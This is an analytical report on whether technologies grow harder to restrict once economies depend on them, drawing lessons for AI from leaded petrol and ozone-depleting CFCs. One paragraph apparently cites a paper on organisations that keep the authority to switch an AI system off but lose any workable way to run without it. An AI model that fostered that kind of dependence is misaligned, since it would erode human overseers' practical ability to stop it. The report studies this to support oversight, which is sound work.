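# Do technologies become harder to restrict once economies and living standards depend on them? Historical cases and their lessons for AI

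## The claim, and why dependence might protect a technology

Governments restrict technologies by banning products, capping output, licensing users, forbidding exports, or setting a date after which sales are illegal. According to a familiar claim, such limits are easy to impose while a technology is young, but come slowly or not at all once jobs, investment and daily life depend on it. The standard examples used to be cars and nuclear power, but today the example is usually artificial intelligence (AI).

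In AI policy, the claim has become an argument that governments that may one day want to hold back advanced AI should perhaps prepare before offices, armies and households rely on it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the most visible harms of restraint will grow as AI spreads through the economy and private life, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Investors add to the pressure by building data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett does not treat this obstacle as permanent, rating it "difficult" to reverse, between continued progress in algorithms ("almost impossible") and the political influence of AI companies ("reversible").

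In this report, a restriction is a binding limit on making, selling, exporting or using a technology, whether partial or a complete ban. A technology is embedded when a large share of production, jobs, public revenue or household consumption relies on it. Dependence is what users would lose if they had to switch to the best available alternative. A technology can be embedded without much dependence on it. For example, a product may be in every kitchen, but users would lose little by giving it up if a substitute that does the job well enough for them to switch costs only a few pence more.

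"Harder to restrict" could mean that governments adopt fewer restrictions, enforce them less, or reverse them more often. It could also mean longer phase-outs, in which restrictions tighten on a published schedule until use ends, or more exemptions, which keep some uses lawful, usually because no substitute is ready. These measures need not move together. A government can take thirty years to phase out a technology and still end with a total ban, or impose a ban overnight and abandon it within months. The number of restrictions is an especially unreliable measure, because a technology in wide use does more harm in total and so gives governments more reasons to act. Technologies that people abandoned before wide use, which some writers on AI cite, also provide little evidence about dependence, because nobody depended on them yet.

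The evidence needed also depends on how strong the claim is. A single complete ban on an embedded technology refutes the claim that governments can no longer restrict such technologies. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that they can do so only slowly and at great cost, which has to be tested by comparing cases.

### Collingridge's dilemma, and his way out of it

The best-known version of the claim comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". He called this later condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) explain in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that technologies that have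 spread come to depend on one another, so anyone who wants to change one has to deal with the others. They also observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", which makes his claim harder to check against history. Economists have since modelled this question of timing formally.

Controlling an entrenched technology is costly and slow but not impossible, and Collingridge meant his dilemma as a problem to solve. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but overlook most of his proposed solutions. He wanted societies to keep their options open and never rely on one technology alone; a system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few very large units. He wanted them to prefer technologies whose errors they can find quickly and correct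 cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since less money is then lost if the choice turns out badly. He also wanted societies to manage entrenchment by continuing to monitor and debate established technologies, and to accept that this would sometimes require reversing a deep commitment.

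He also listed warning signs: long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He argued that planners cause some of the trouble themselves. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners forecast high demand to be safe and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right. Because they count only unmet demand as an error, they never recognise overbuilding as a mistake.

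These remedies have drawbacks. Flexible systems give up economies of scale, and Liebert and Schmidt suspect that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might develop no new technologies. Genus and Stirling add that he never says how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence. They also think his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to require fast, large-scale change.

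### How use might turn into protection

Collingridge identified the problem, and economists, political scientists and psychologists have since given more detailed reasons to expect control to become harder. Distinguishing these reasons matters because they do not all have the same remedy.

Sunk capital is the simplest reason dependence might protect a technology. The owner of a finished plant will run it as long as revenue covers wages, fuel and repairs. A rival technology must also earn back the cost of building, so being somewhat better is not enough to displace the installed base, which is the equipment, skills and habits already built around the old technology. A ban would wipe out the plant's remaining value, so the owner has a reason to spend up to that amount to stop it.

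Increasing returns work differently, because each new adopter makes the technology more attractive to the next. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gave the standard account, and his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) sets out the model step by step. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter chooses the technology with the higher payoff at that moment, and each technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen it.

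Suppose the A-lovers value A at 10 points more than B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone follows taste, and the lead shifts back and forth by chance until one side gets far enough ahead. If B leads by more than ten adopters, even the A-lovers choose B, which lengthens the lead, and nobody chooses A again. The market has reached lock-in, where past adoption makes it hard to switch even if the other technology would have been better. A small subsidy to A now achieves nothing because the gap grows with every purchase, though a large one may tip the entire market to A. Arthur's famous example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY layout in 1873 to stop type bars from jamming, employers bought it, typists learned it, and it remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

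Two cautions apply when extending this argument to bans. First, many technologies do not behave this way. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, and Arthur found that rival technologies can share a market where learning runs out. (Unruh's "carbon lock-in" extends the idea to fossil fuels and adds the role of institutions.) Second, Arthur's result concerns taxes and subsidies at the margin, whereas a binding rule can move everybody at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts how the Gauge Act of 1846 ended Britain's railway "gauge war". If much of a technology's value comes from other people using it too, a law that moves all its users together destroys less value than it seems to.

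People who benefit from a technology can organise politically to defend it. The gains from a new product usually come at once and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on everybody a little. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, treats this pattern as the root of most regulatory trouble. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why it favours the people who gain. A law that protects everyone also protects those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member of a large group does best by leaving the campaigning to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be big enough to justify funding the lobbying single-handedly. Jedlička imagines AI companies, their suppliers and their workers forming such a bloc, though he thinks an opposing bloc of displaced workers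 is equally likely.

Olson's argument does not cover ordinary users, who are as dispersed as the victims. Many millions of customers can protect a technology by voting, or when a company claims to speak for them, but they hardly ever organise to do so. The makers of a substitute, however, are a small group that would gain a great deal from a ban.

Policies can also create their own supporters. In a 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the economic idea of increasing returns to politics. When a government builds motorways, for instance, families buy houses that only a car can reach and shops move to the ring road. A generation later, a large part of the electorate has a stake in cheap driving that did not exist when the policy began. Jedlička, who draws on Pierson, attributes lock-in more to coordination, sunk costs and organisational routine than to technical merit.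 The same mechanism could entrench restrictions. A ban that gives a market to the makers of substitutes also gains defenders, and on this reasoning it should become harder to repeal over time.

Governments can themselves come to depend on a technology for revenue. Fuel duties, mineral royalties and income tax from a large industry's workers fund spending that ministers have already promised. A finance ministry has to find that money elsewhere before it can support a ban, and the more effective the ban, the sooner the revenue falls.

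Households may resist a ban more strongly once they own a product, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, from people's choices between gambles, that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. What counts as a loss depends on the starting point, which is usually what a person already has. A ban therefore takes something away from an owner, while someone who never owned the product only misses a possible gain. Opposition could double even if the product became no more useful. I would not rely on the exact number, since laboratory gambles are very different from national politics, and people who have managed without something for a few years may stop feeling its absence. People also experience illness and pollution as losses, so once a product's harm is visible, the same tendency adds to support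 for restricting it.

The slowest mechanism is the decay of alternatives. As users leave an older method, its suppliers close, training courses stop and experienced people retire. The fallback is then worse than the method the new technology displaced, so dependence grows even if the technology never improves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation that relies on AI could keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but have no workable way to operate without it. The paper lists three things that make it possible to stop using the system: independent fallback systems, staff who retain the old expertise, and tested transition procedures.

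### Why the number of users does not settle the matter

Wider use does not necessarily make a technology safer from restriction, because the harm it does can grow as fast as its benefits. Suppose a product is worth 40 dollars a year more to each user than the best substitute, and each user's consumption does 60 dollars of harm a year to the population at large. With 1 million users, a ban costs 40 million dollars a year and prevents 60 million dollars of harm. With 100 million users, it costs 4 billion and prevents 6 billion. The benefits lost and the harm avoided have both grown a hundredfold, so the case for the ban is as strong as before.

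Something other than the number of users has to change to make a ban less worthwhile. Suppose every user has bought $200 worth of equipment that works only with the technology, and a ban would force them to replace it. If the ban gains society $20 per user per year, it takes ten years to recover the replacement cost, whereas a ban before anyone bought the equipment would have produced a net gain from the start. The delay comes from the investment each user has already made, and it is the same however many users there are.

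A shortage of substitutes does more damage. Suppose, ignoring the equipment, that the substitute's makers can take on only 5 million new customers a year, and that going without either product costs a person 400 dollars a year. If the technology has 1 million users, they can all switch at once. If it has 100 million, an overnight ban would leave 95 million people with neither product in the first year, at a cost of 38 billion dollars, to prevent 6 billion dollars of harm. A phase-out that keeps pace with supply still gains 20 dollars a year for each person who switches, but it takes twenty years, and the remaining users do 57 billion dollars of harm in the meantime. Here wide use does matter, because the substitute's makers cannot grow fast enough to serve everyone at once. If they could expand faster, the phase-out would be shorter.

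Organised interests can block even a ban that passes the test. If ten producers together make a profit of 1 billion dollars a year, and substitutes are again ready for everyone, the ban still leaves society 1 billion dollars a year better off after counting the lost profit. But each producer would lose 100 million dollars a year, while each of 300 million citizens would gain protection worth 20 dollars a year. Loss aversion could have a similar effect among users, who may feel their 40-dollar loss as if it were 90 dollars.

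The history of regulation gives some support to this reading. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, advocates of environmental controls often lose at first, then find their case easier to make. Growing traffic and industrial output make the harm harder to dismiss, while engineers show that cleaner methods work at moderate cost. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. According to the article, this pattern occurs mainly where people already knew how the harm came about, as with known pollutants. By the article's standard, late controls are a success only if they arrive before nature suffers sudden or irreversible damage.

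### Jones's rival mechanism: richer people buy more safety

Prosperity itself might make restriction easier. The reasoning comes from "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. As growth makes people richer, each extra dollar is worth less to them and being alive is worth more, so another year of growth becomes less worth the risk.

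In symbols, let *c* be consumption, *u*(*c*) the utility of a year of life at that level of consumption, and *u*′(*c*) the utility of a little more consumption. With growth at rate *g* and a yearly risk of death δ, it pays to continue for as long as

*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) > δ × *u*(*c*).

The left side is the gain from another year's growth, and the right side is the expected loss from the risk. The comparison depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ and which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

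Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, values similar to those Jones uses. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 1, utility is 6 + ln *c*, and the rule is to continue until ln *c* reaches 4. This takes about forty years, by which time consumption is 55 times today's level and the cumulative risk of extinction is roughly one in three. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, and the rule is to stop when consumption reaches 1.57 times today's level, after about four and a half years and a cumulative risk of around 4 per cent. The two societies differ only in how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Jones adds an important exception. If the AI also prevents deaths from disease, people are weighing lives against lives, and a higher γ no longer does much to limit the risk they accept.

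Jones's result needs care as a political forecast because he works out what would be best for a representative person, leaving out lobbying and elections. Stopping in his model also means forgoing further growth while keeping everything already gained. Withdrawing an embedded technology takes some of those gains away, and the same curvature of utility that makes extra consumption matter less makes these losses matter more. With γ at 2 and consumption at 1, doubling consumption adds half a unit of utility, while halving it removes a whole unit. Barnett's preferred regime for AI makes use of this difference. It would forbid training, the computation that creates a model, above a certain scale, but would still allow inference, the computation that runs models for users, on existing systems.

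### What to look for in the cases

If dependence protects technologies, we would expect phase-outs to take longer where substitutes are scarce and switching is expensive, with the number of users mattering less. Each country would first restrict the uses that people can easily replace, and exempt the ones they cannot. Reversals would be most common where a government withdrew something before a replacement existed. Small, well-organised groups that lose from a restriction would win delays out of proportion to the burden on everyone else. Repeal would become rare once the makers of substitutes had a market to defend.

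If Jones's mechanism holds, by contrast, richer countries should restrict the same hazard earlier and more strictly, and a country should tighten its rules as its income rises. Caps on further expansion should pass more easily than withdrawal. Countries should be most willing to restrict technologies that threaten lives and mainly provide comfort, and least willing to restrict those that feed people or keep them alive. Early action by a rich country is weak evidence on its own, because rich countries also find substitutes more easily. Better evidence comes from cases where a rich country relies heavily on a technology it has come to think dangerous and has no substitute ready, because dependence should then delay action while wealth should speed it up.

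## Leaded petrol, from 1923 to 2021

American authorities tried twice to restrict lead in petrol. The first attempt, in the mid-1920s, failed, even though the additive had been on sale for only about two years and few drivers needed it. The second began in the 1970s, when about nine-tenths of the country's petrol contained lead, and it succeeded. If dependence mattered most, the first attempt should have succeeded and the second should have failed.

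### What the lead did

A petrol engine squeezes fuel and air together before a spark ignites them. If the pressure is too high, part of the mixture goes off early and the engine "knocks", which wastes power. Octane ratings measure how well a fuel resists knocking. In December 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), reports that this amount cost a penny. Midgley expected to take a fifth of the market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

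General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the lead additive through a joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation. As its use spread, carmakers could design engines with higher compression, which run badly on lower-octane fuel, and refiners had less reason to buy equipment that raises octane without lead.

### The opportunity of 1925

In the last week of October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and similar symptoms. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that only 49 people worked there. Deaths at other plants then came to light. In 1925 a campaigner put the total at 11, but Kovarik's figures for each plant add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of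 the federal Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington, and at its close Ethyl suspended production and sales for more than nine months.

The companies told the conference that there was no alternative to leaded petrol. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yet Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend that Howard privately rated as equal or superior to leaded petrol in resisting knock. Petrol with 10 to 20 per cent ethanol also worked as well as leaded petrol, and a Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference described its routine use in some two dozen other countries. Kovarik concludes that the companies lied about alternatives. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, made the narrower claim that these methods could not treat the great bulk of ordinary petrol, which the blends on sale do not disprove.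 Still, a ban in 1925 would have made fuel more expensive and slowed progress in engines, but it would not have taken any cars off the road.

Sales resumed because of a decision about the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the makers to show that leaded petrol was harmless before they sold it. Most public health officials thought it unfair to ban the product without definite proof of harm. The Surgeon General gave the question to a committee of medical experts, who had about seven months to answer it. They examined 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with workers in two dusty lead plants. The study could detect obvious poisoning in adults after a couple of years, but not slow damage to children. To assess exposure in the street, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which implied that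 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine.

In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further research, but Congress never did. Collingridge's dilemma only partly fits this episode, because the companies had helped keep the harm unknown. The federal Bureau of Mines had studied exhaust fumes with company money, under a contract that let Ethyl veto publication.

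### Forty years of company science

Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, ran most of the research that followed. He taught that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Public health agencies and medical associations largely accepted this. By 1985, federal health officials called for follow-up of any child above 25 micrograms, and they later lowered the figure to 10.

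The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the case for leaded petrol after he kept finding lead contamination in his samples while trying to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe told a Senate committee the following year that leaded petrol posed no public health problem, so there was no need to consider alternatives. Patterson lost research funding because of his position, but later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments supported him. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from schoolchildren and found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after he allowed for social class.

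### How the United States removed it

The first push to take lead out of petrol came from another technology, the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, proposed to do this with catalytic converters. Lead destroys them, so a powerful industry now needed unleaded fuel.

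The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered all but the smallest filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. New cars with catalytic converters, which became standard from the 1975 model year, had narrow fuel inlets that only unleaded nozzles fitted. Nobody had to give up an existing car, so the number of cars using leaded petrol fell as old ones wore out.

The agency also announced in 1973 that refiners would have to cut the average lead content of their petrol, then about 2.2 grams a gallon, to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl sued and won in 1974. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the agency could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. This was close to what Henderson had asked for half a century earlier. The agency meanwhile postponed the limits to 1979. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*,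 give the standards that finally took effect:

| In force from | Limit, grams of lead per gallon | Petrol counted in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 (0.8 in the first year for refineries that raised unleaded output) | All petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | Ban in road fuel | |

The 1982 limit closed a loophole, although it looks looser than the limit before it. The earlier limit was an average across all petrol, so a refinery that sold more unleaded petrol could put more lead into the rest.

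Small refineries were at first allowed to use more lead. The smallest could use 2.65 grams a gallon, and about 60 per cent of refineries counted as small. In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead rules, and *Leading the Charge* (Loeb) recounts that all sides expected it to weaken them. Instead the Environmental Protection Agency tightened them the next year, with support from refiners who had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s. Newell and Rogers attribute the refiners' change of position to self-interest. Large refiners had already begun investing in equipment to replace lead, so they gained by keeping the rules and ending their small competitors' exemptions. New health evidence and opposition from doctors and environmental groups also made the rules harder to relax. The makers of lead additives kept fighting, and the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which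 campaigned against lead, lists attempts to reverse the phase-out in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

Trading made the tighter limits easier for small refineries to meet. From late 1982, a refinery using 1.2 grams a gallon could comply by paying another to make the same amount of petrol with 1.0 gram. During 1985 refineries could also "bank" any lead allowance they did not use, and draw on it until the end of 1987. They banked 10.6 billion grams. By mid-1987 traded rights covered more than half of all the lead in use, and they mostly passed from large refiners to small ones. Newell and Rogers put the savings from trading and banking at hundreds of millions of dollars. But hundreds of service stations registered as refineries, diluted leaded petrol with alcohol and sold the resulting credits, and some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made.

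### The 1985 analysis

By then lead use was falling more slowly than the agency had forecast. In 1983 about 15.5 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. Drivers paid roughly 7 cents a gallon less for leaded petrol, although it was less than 2 cents cheaper to make. In a modern car, leaded petrol ruined the catalytic converter and raised hydrocarbon emissions sixfold.

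The agency's economists compared costs and benefits to decide how far to tighten the limit. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated the costs using a computer model of American refining that finds the cheapest way to meet the demand for fuel. The economists ran the model with a limit of 1.1 grams of lead a gallon, then with a tighter one, and took the difference in refining costs as the cost of the rule. They estimated that a limit of 0.1 grams would cost $608 million in 1986, in 1983 prices.

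The agency estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms that year. Each case avoided would save about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, or about $600 million in total. This figure left out lasting damage to children's minds. Cleaner exhaust from working converters added $222 million. Drivers would save about $1.1 billion on spark plugs, exhaust systems, oil changes and fuel, because leaded petrol corrodes engines. The benefits came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. New studies linking lead to blood pressure in men would have added $5.9 billion, most of it from some 5,000 deaths avoided, valued at $1 million each. The agency did not rely on these studies because other scientists had not yet had time to review them.

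The savings on maintenance and fuel matter most for dependence because they exceeded the whole refining cost. On these figures, drivers as a group would have gained by giving up leaded petrol even if lead were harmless, although not every driver would have. *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal to reduce leaded gasoline use*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, found that low-income and Hispanic households with vehicles were more likely than average to own ones that needed leaded fuel, so their costs would be comparatively high. Many very small refineries also closed, though they were losing other federal support at the same time.

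Schwartz (1994) later argued that the analysis had "neutralized the cost issue" and left only timing in dispute. He was judging his own work, and the large refiners had already changed sides, which removed much of the opposition. But the limit fell by 91 per cent within a year of the final rule.

Average blood lead in American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The removal of lead from petrol was a large cause, though lead also disappeared from food cans and new paint. In survey data from the late 1970s, blood lead rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell as refiners used less lead. Schwartz and colleagues attributed about half of the lead in people's blood that decade to petrol, and experiments that traced petrol lead by its isotopes produced similar estimates.

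### The last users

The agency stopped at 0.1 grams a gallon in 1986 because it feared that valve seats in older engines, especially those in trucks and farm machinery, might wear without lead. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, records the agency's view that such engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon. The evidence for this danger was weak. The US Army had switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s and detected no increase in valve trouble. Leaded petrol made up less than 1 per cent of petrol sales when the ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996. Aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm equipment were exempt.

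The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and 25 sub-Saharan countries agreed to a phase-out in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Rich countries phased it out first, as Jones's reasoning would predict, but they also had better-equipped refineries. According to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, many governments had already decided to act but were held up by uncertainty about substitutes, costs, refineries and older vehicles.

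Many piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel. The standard grade may contain about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, roughly as much as the petrol American motorists bought in 1973. High-compression aircraft engines need the fuel's high octane, and any replacement must also satisfy safety regulators. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 therefore requires American airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an approved unleaded replacement. The aviation authorities and industry aim to end its use by the end of 2030. In the European Union, companies have needed an authorisation, or a pending application submitted by the deadline, to blend tetraethyl lead into fuel since 1 May 2025.

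### Dependence or control of the evidence?

The American road-fuel ban came seventy years after the committee's report. For about the first forty of those years, until Patterson's paper, hardly anyone outside the industry was studying the hazard, and the industry's control of the evidence explains that delay better than dependence on leaded petrol does. Dependence explains more of the thirteen years between the 1973 schedule and the 0.1-gram limit, when refiners needed new equipment and old cars had to wear out, although Ethyl's lawsuit and the postponements took up part of that time. In the final decade, the continued sale of leaded fuel protected a small number of old engines.

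The effects of dependence on leaded petrol and of industry control over the science cannot be separated exactly. The two grew together, because wide use produced the profits that paid for Kehoe's laboratory. Better evidence was also not enough to bring action by itself. Patterson testified to Congress in 1966, but federal limits came only once carmakers wanted lead out of petrol for their own reasons.

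The companies also shaped what officials believed about dependence on lead. In 1925 they denied that substitutes existed, and after the war an industry-friendly research foundation reported that replacing lead would be prohibitively expensive. The agency's economists eventually calculated that most drivers would lose nothing if lead were restricted.

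## Ozone-depleting chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and farming

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike that of leaded petrol, lets us examine whether governments find it easier to restrict a technology where people can readily do without it. Leaded petrol had one main use, whereas the same few CFCs propelled hairspray, cooled food, cleaned circuit boards and expanded plastic foam, and governments ended these uses at very different speeds.

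Thomas Midgley, whose team discovered leaded petrol, also led the General Motors research that produced CFCs in the late 1920s. At the time, refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were cheap and neither toxic nor flammable. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

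CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over years they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone (O₃) in two reactions. It first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, and then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom. The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

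The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, after CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts ozone depletion among the hardest kinds of cases for regulators. When scientists discover a new way that a familiar product does harm, honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with lobbying by the people who sell it.

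### Spray cans

In the mid-1970s aerosol sprays accounted for over half of American CFC use. Despite their many users, they were not the hardest use to stop, because few people needed a CFC spray. Pumps, roll-on sticks and cans that used butane or propane did the same job, often for less money.

Companies began to switch before any federal rule required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required labels on them. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science. A company spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans. Those figures greatly overstated the economic harm a ban on CFC propellants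 would do, because they included other uses of CFCs and because factories could fill their cans with another gas.

The federal ban took effect in three steps over six months, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978. Aerosol manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them two months later, and interstate shipments ended on 15 April 1979. Shops could sell their remaining stock. The exemptions covered some medical inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides, and sprays for electrical cleaning and aircraft maintenance.

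According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), CFC use in aerosols fell by about 95 per cent, which cut the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half. This happened within five years of the first scientific paper, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The exempt uses lasted far longer. In *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2008), the American drug regulator, FDA, allowed CFC inhalers containing epinephrine, an asthma drug, until the end of 2011, 33 years after the ban on other sprays.

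### The uses that remained

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs, but it did not adopt the proposal. Use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by 1985 the United States consumed more CFCs than it had before 1974.

Part of the reason was dependence. Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, examined about 100 ways of cutting emissions from the remaining uses and found only nine that seemed possible without serious economic effects nationwide. A limit on total production looked cheaper. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that a cap would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million and cause up to 2,000 layoffs. But by raising prices, it would also transfer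 up to twelve times as much, or around $4 billion, from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. The cap could therefore be very expensive for companies that bought CFCs, even though it was fairly cheap for the country. DuPont helped organise these companies and the other producers into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

Dependence cannot account for the whole delay, because the scientific case also weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but it lowered that estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in its reports of 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new controls, and much of the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from spray cans.

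The lack of substitutes was partly a result of the lack of regulation. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements, but those that were safe enough cost more than CFCs. Customers would not pay extra while CFCs remained legal, so in the early 1980s the company stopped funding the research.

### DuPont changes sides

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. The following year Environmental Protection Agency officials said that CFC production would have to fall by 85 per cent immediately to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont still denied any immediate danger but called for a worldwide limit on emissions. It also said that, with the right incentives, alternatives could be available in volume in about five years. Most of that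 time would go on toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment.

DuPont said it changed its position because of the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered at least as much. The aerosol ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed, and their prices had not risen after inflation for a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large firms had the skill to make them. Customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to another American rule. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European governments had let their companies keep selling CFCs for aerosols.

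The order of events partly supports Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont endorsed limits in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine had caused the Antarctic hole, and a year before aircraft measurements gave strong evidence that it had. But the company resisted deeper cuts for some time after it had an interest in selling substitutes. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study from Greenpeace, quotes the company's testimony to Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the company gave no date.

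DuPont did not have substitutes ready for most of its customers when it made this promise. Replacements for refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company warned of "changes in everyday living" if substitutes came late, such as redesigning airtight buildings to let in a breeze. DuPont changed its position because substitutes were in prospect and it expected governments to soon force customers to buy them. The discoveries about ozone had made government action likely.

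Even then, DuPont misjudged how fast CFCs could be phased out. In January 1990 it testified that ending them by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects failed industry predictions. By 1991 its executives were urging the Environmental Protection Agency to move faster. Rich countries ended almost all production by the start of 1996, six months before the date DuPont had warned against.

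### The Montreal Protocol

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It limited both production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Falkner (2005) calls the original agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and its members soon tightened it twice. For industrialised countries, the main terms were:

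| Agreement | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, then a 50 per cent cut by 1998 | Freeze on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
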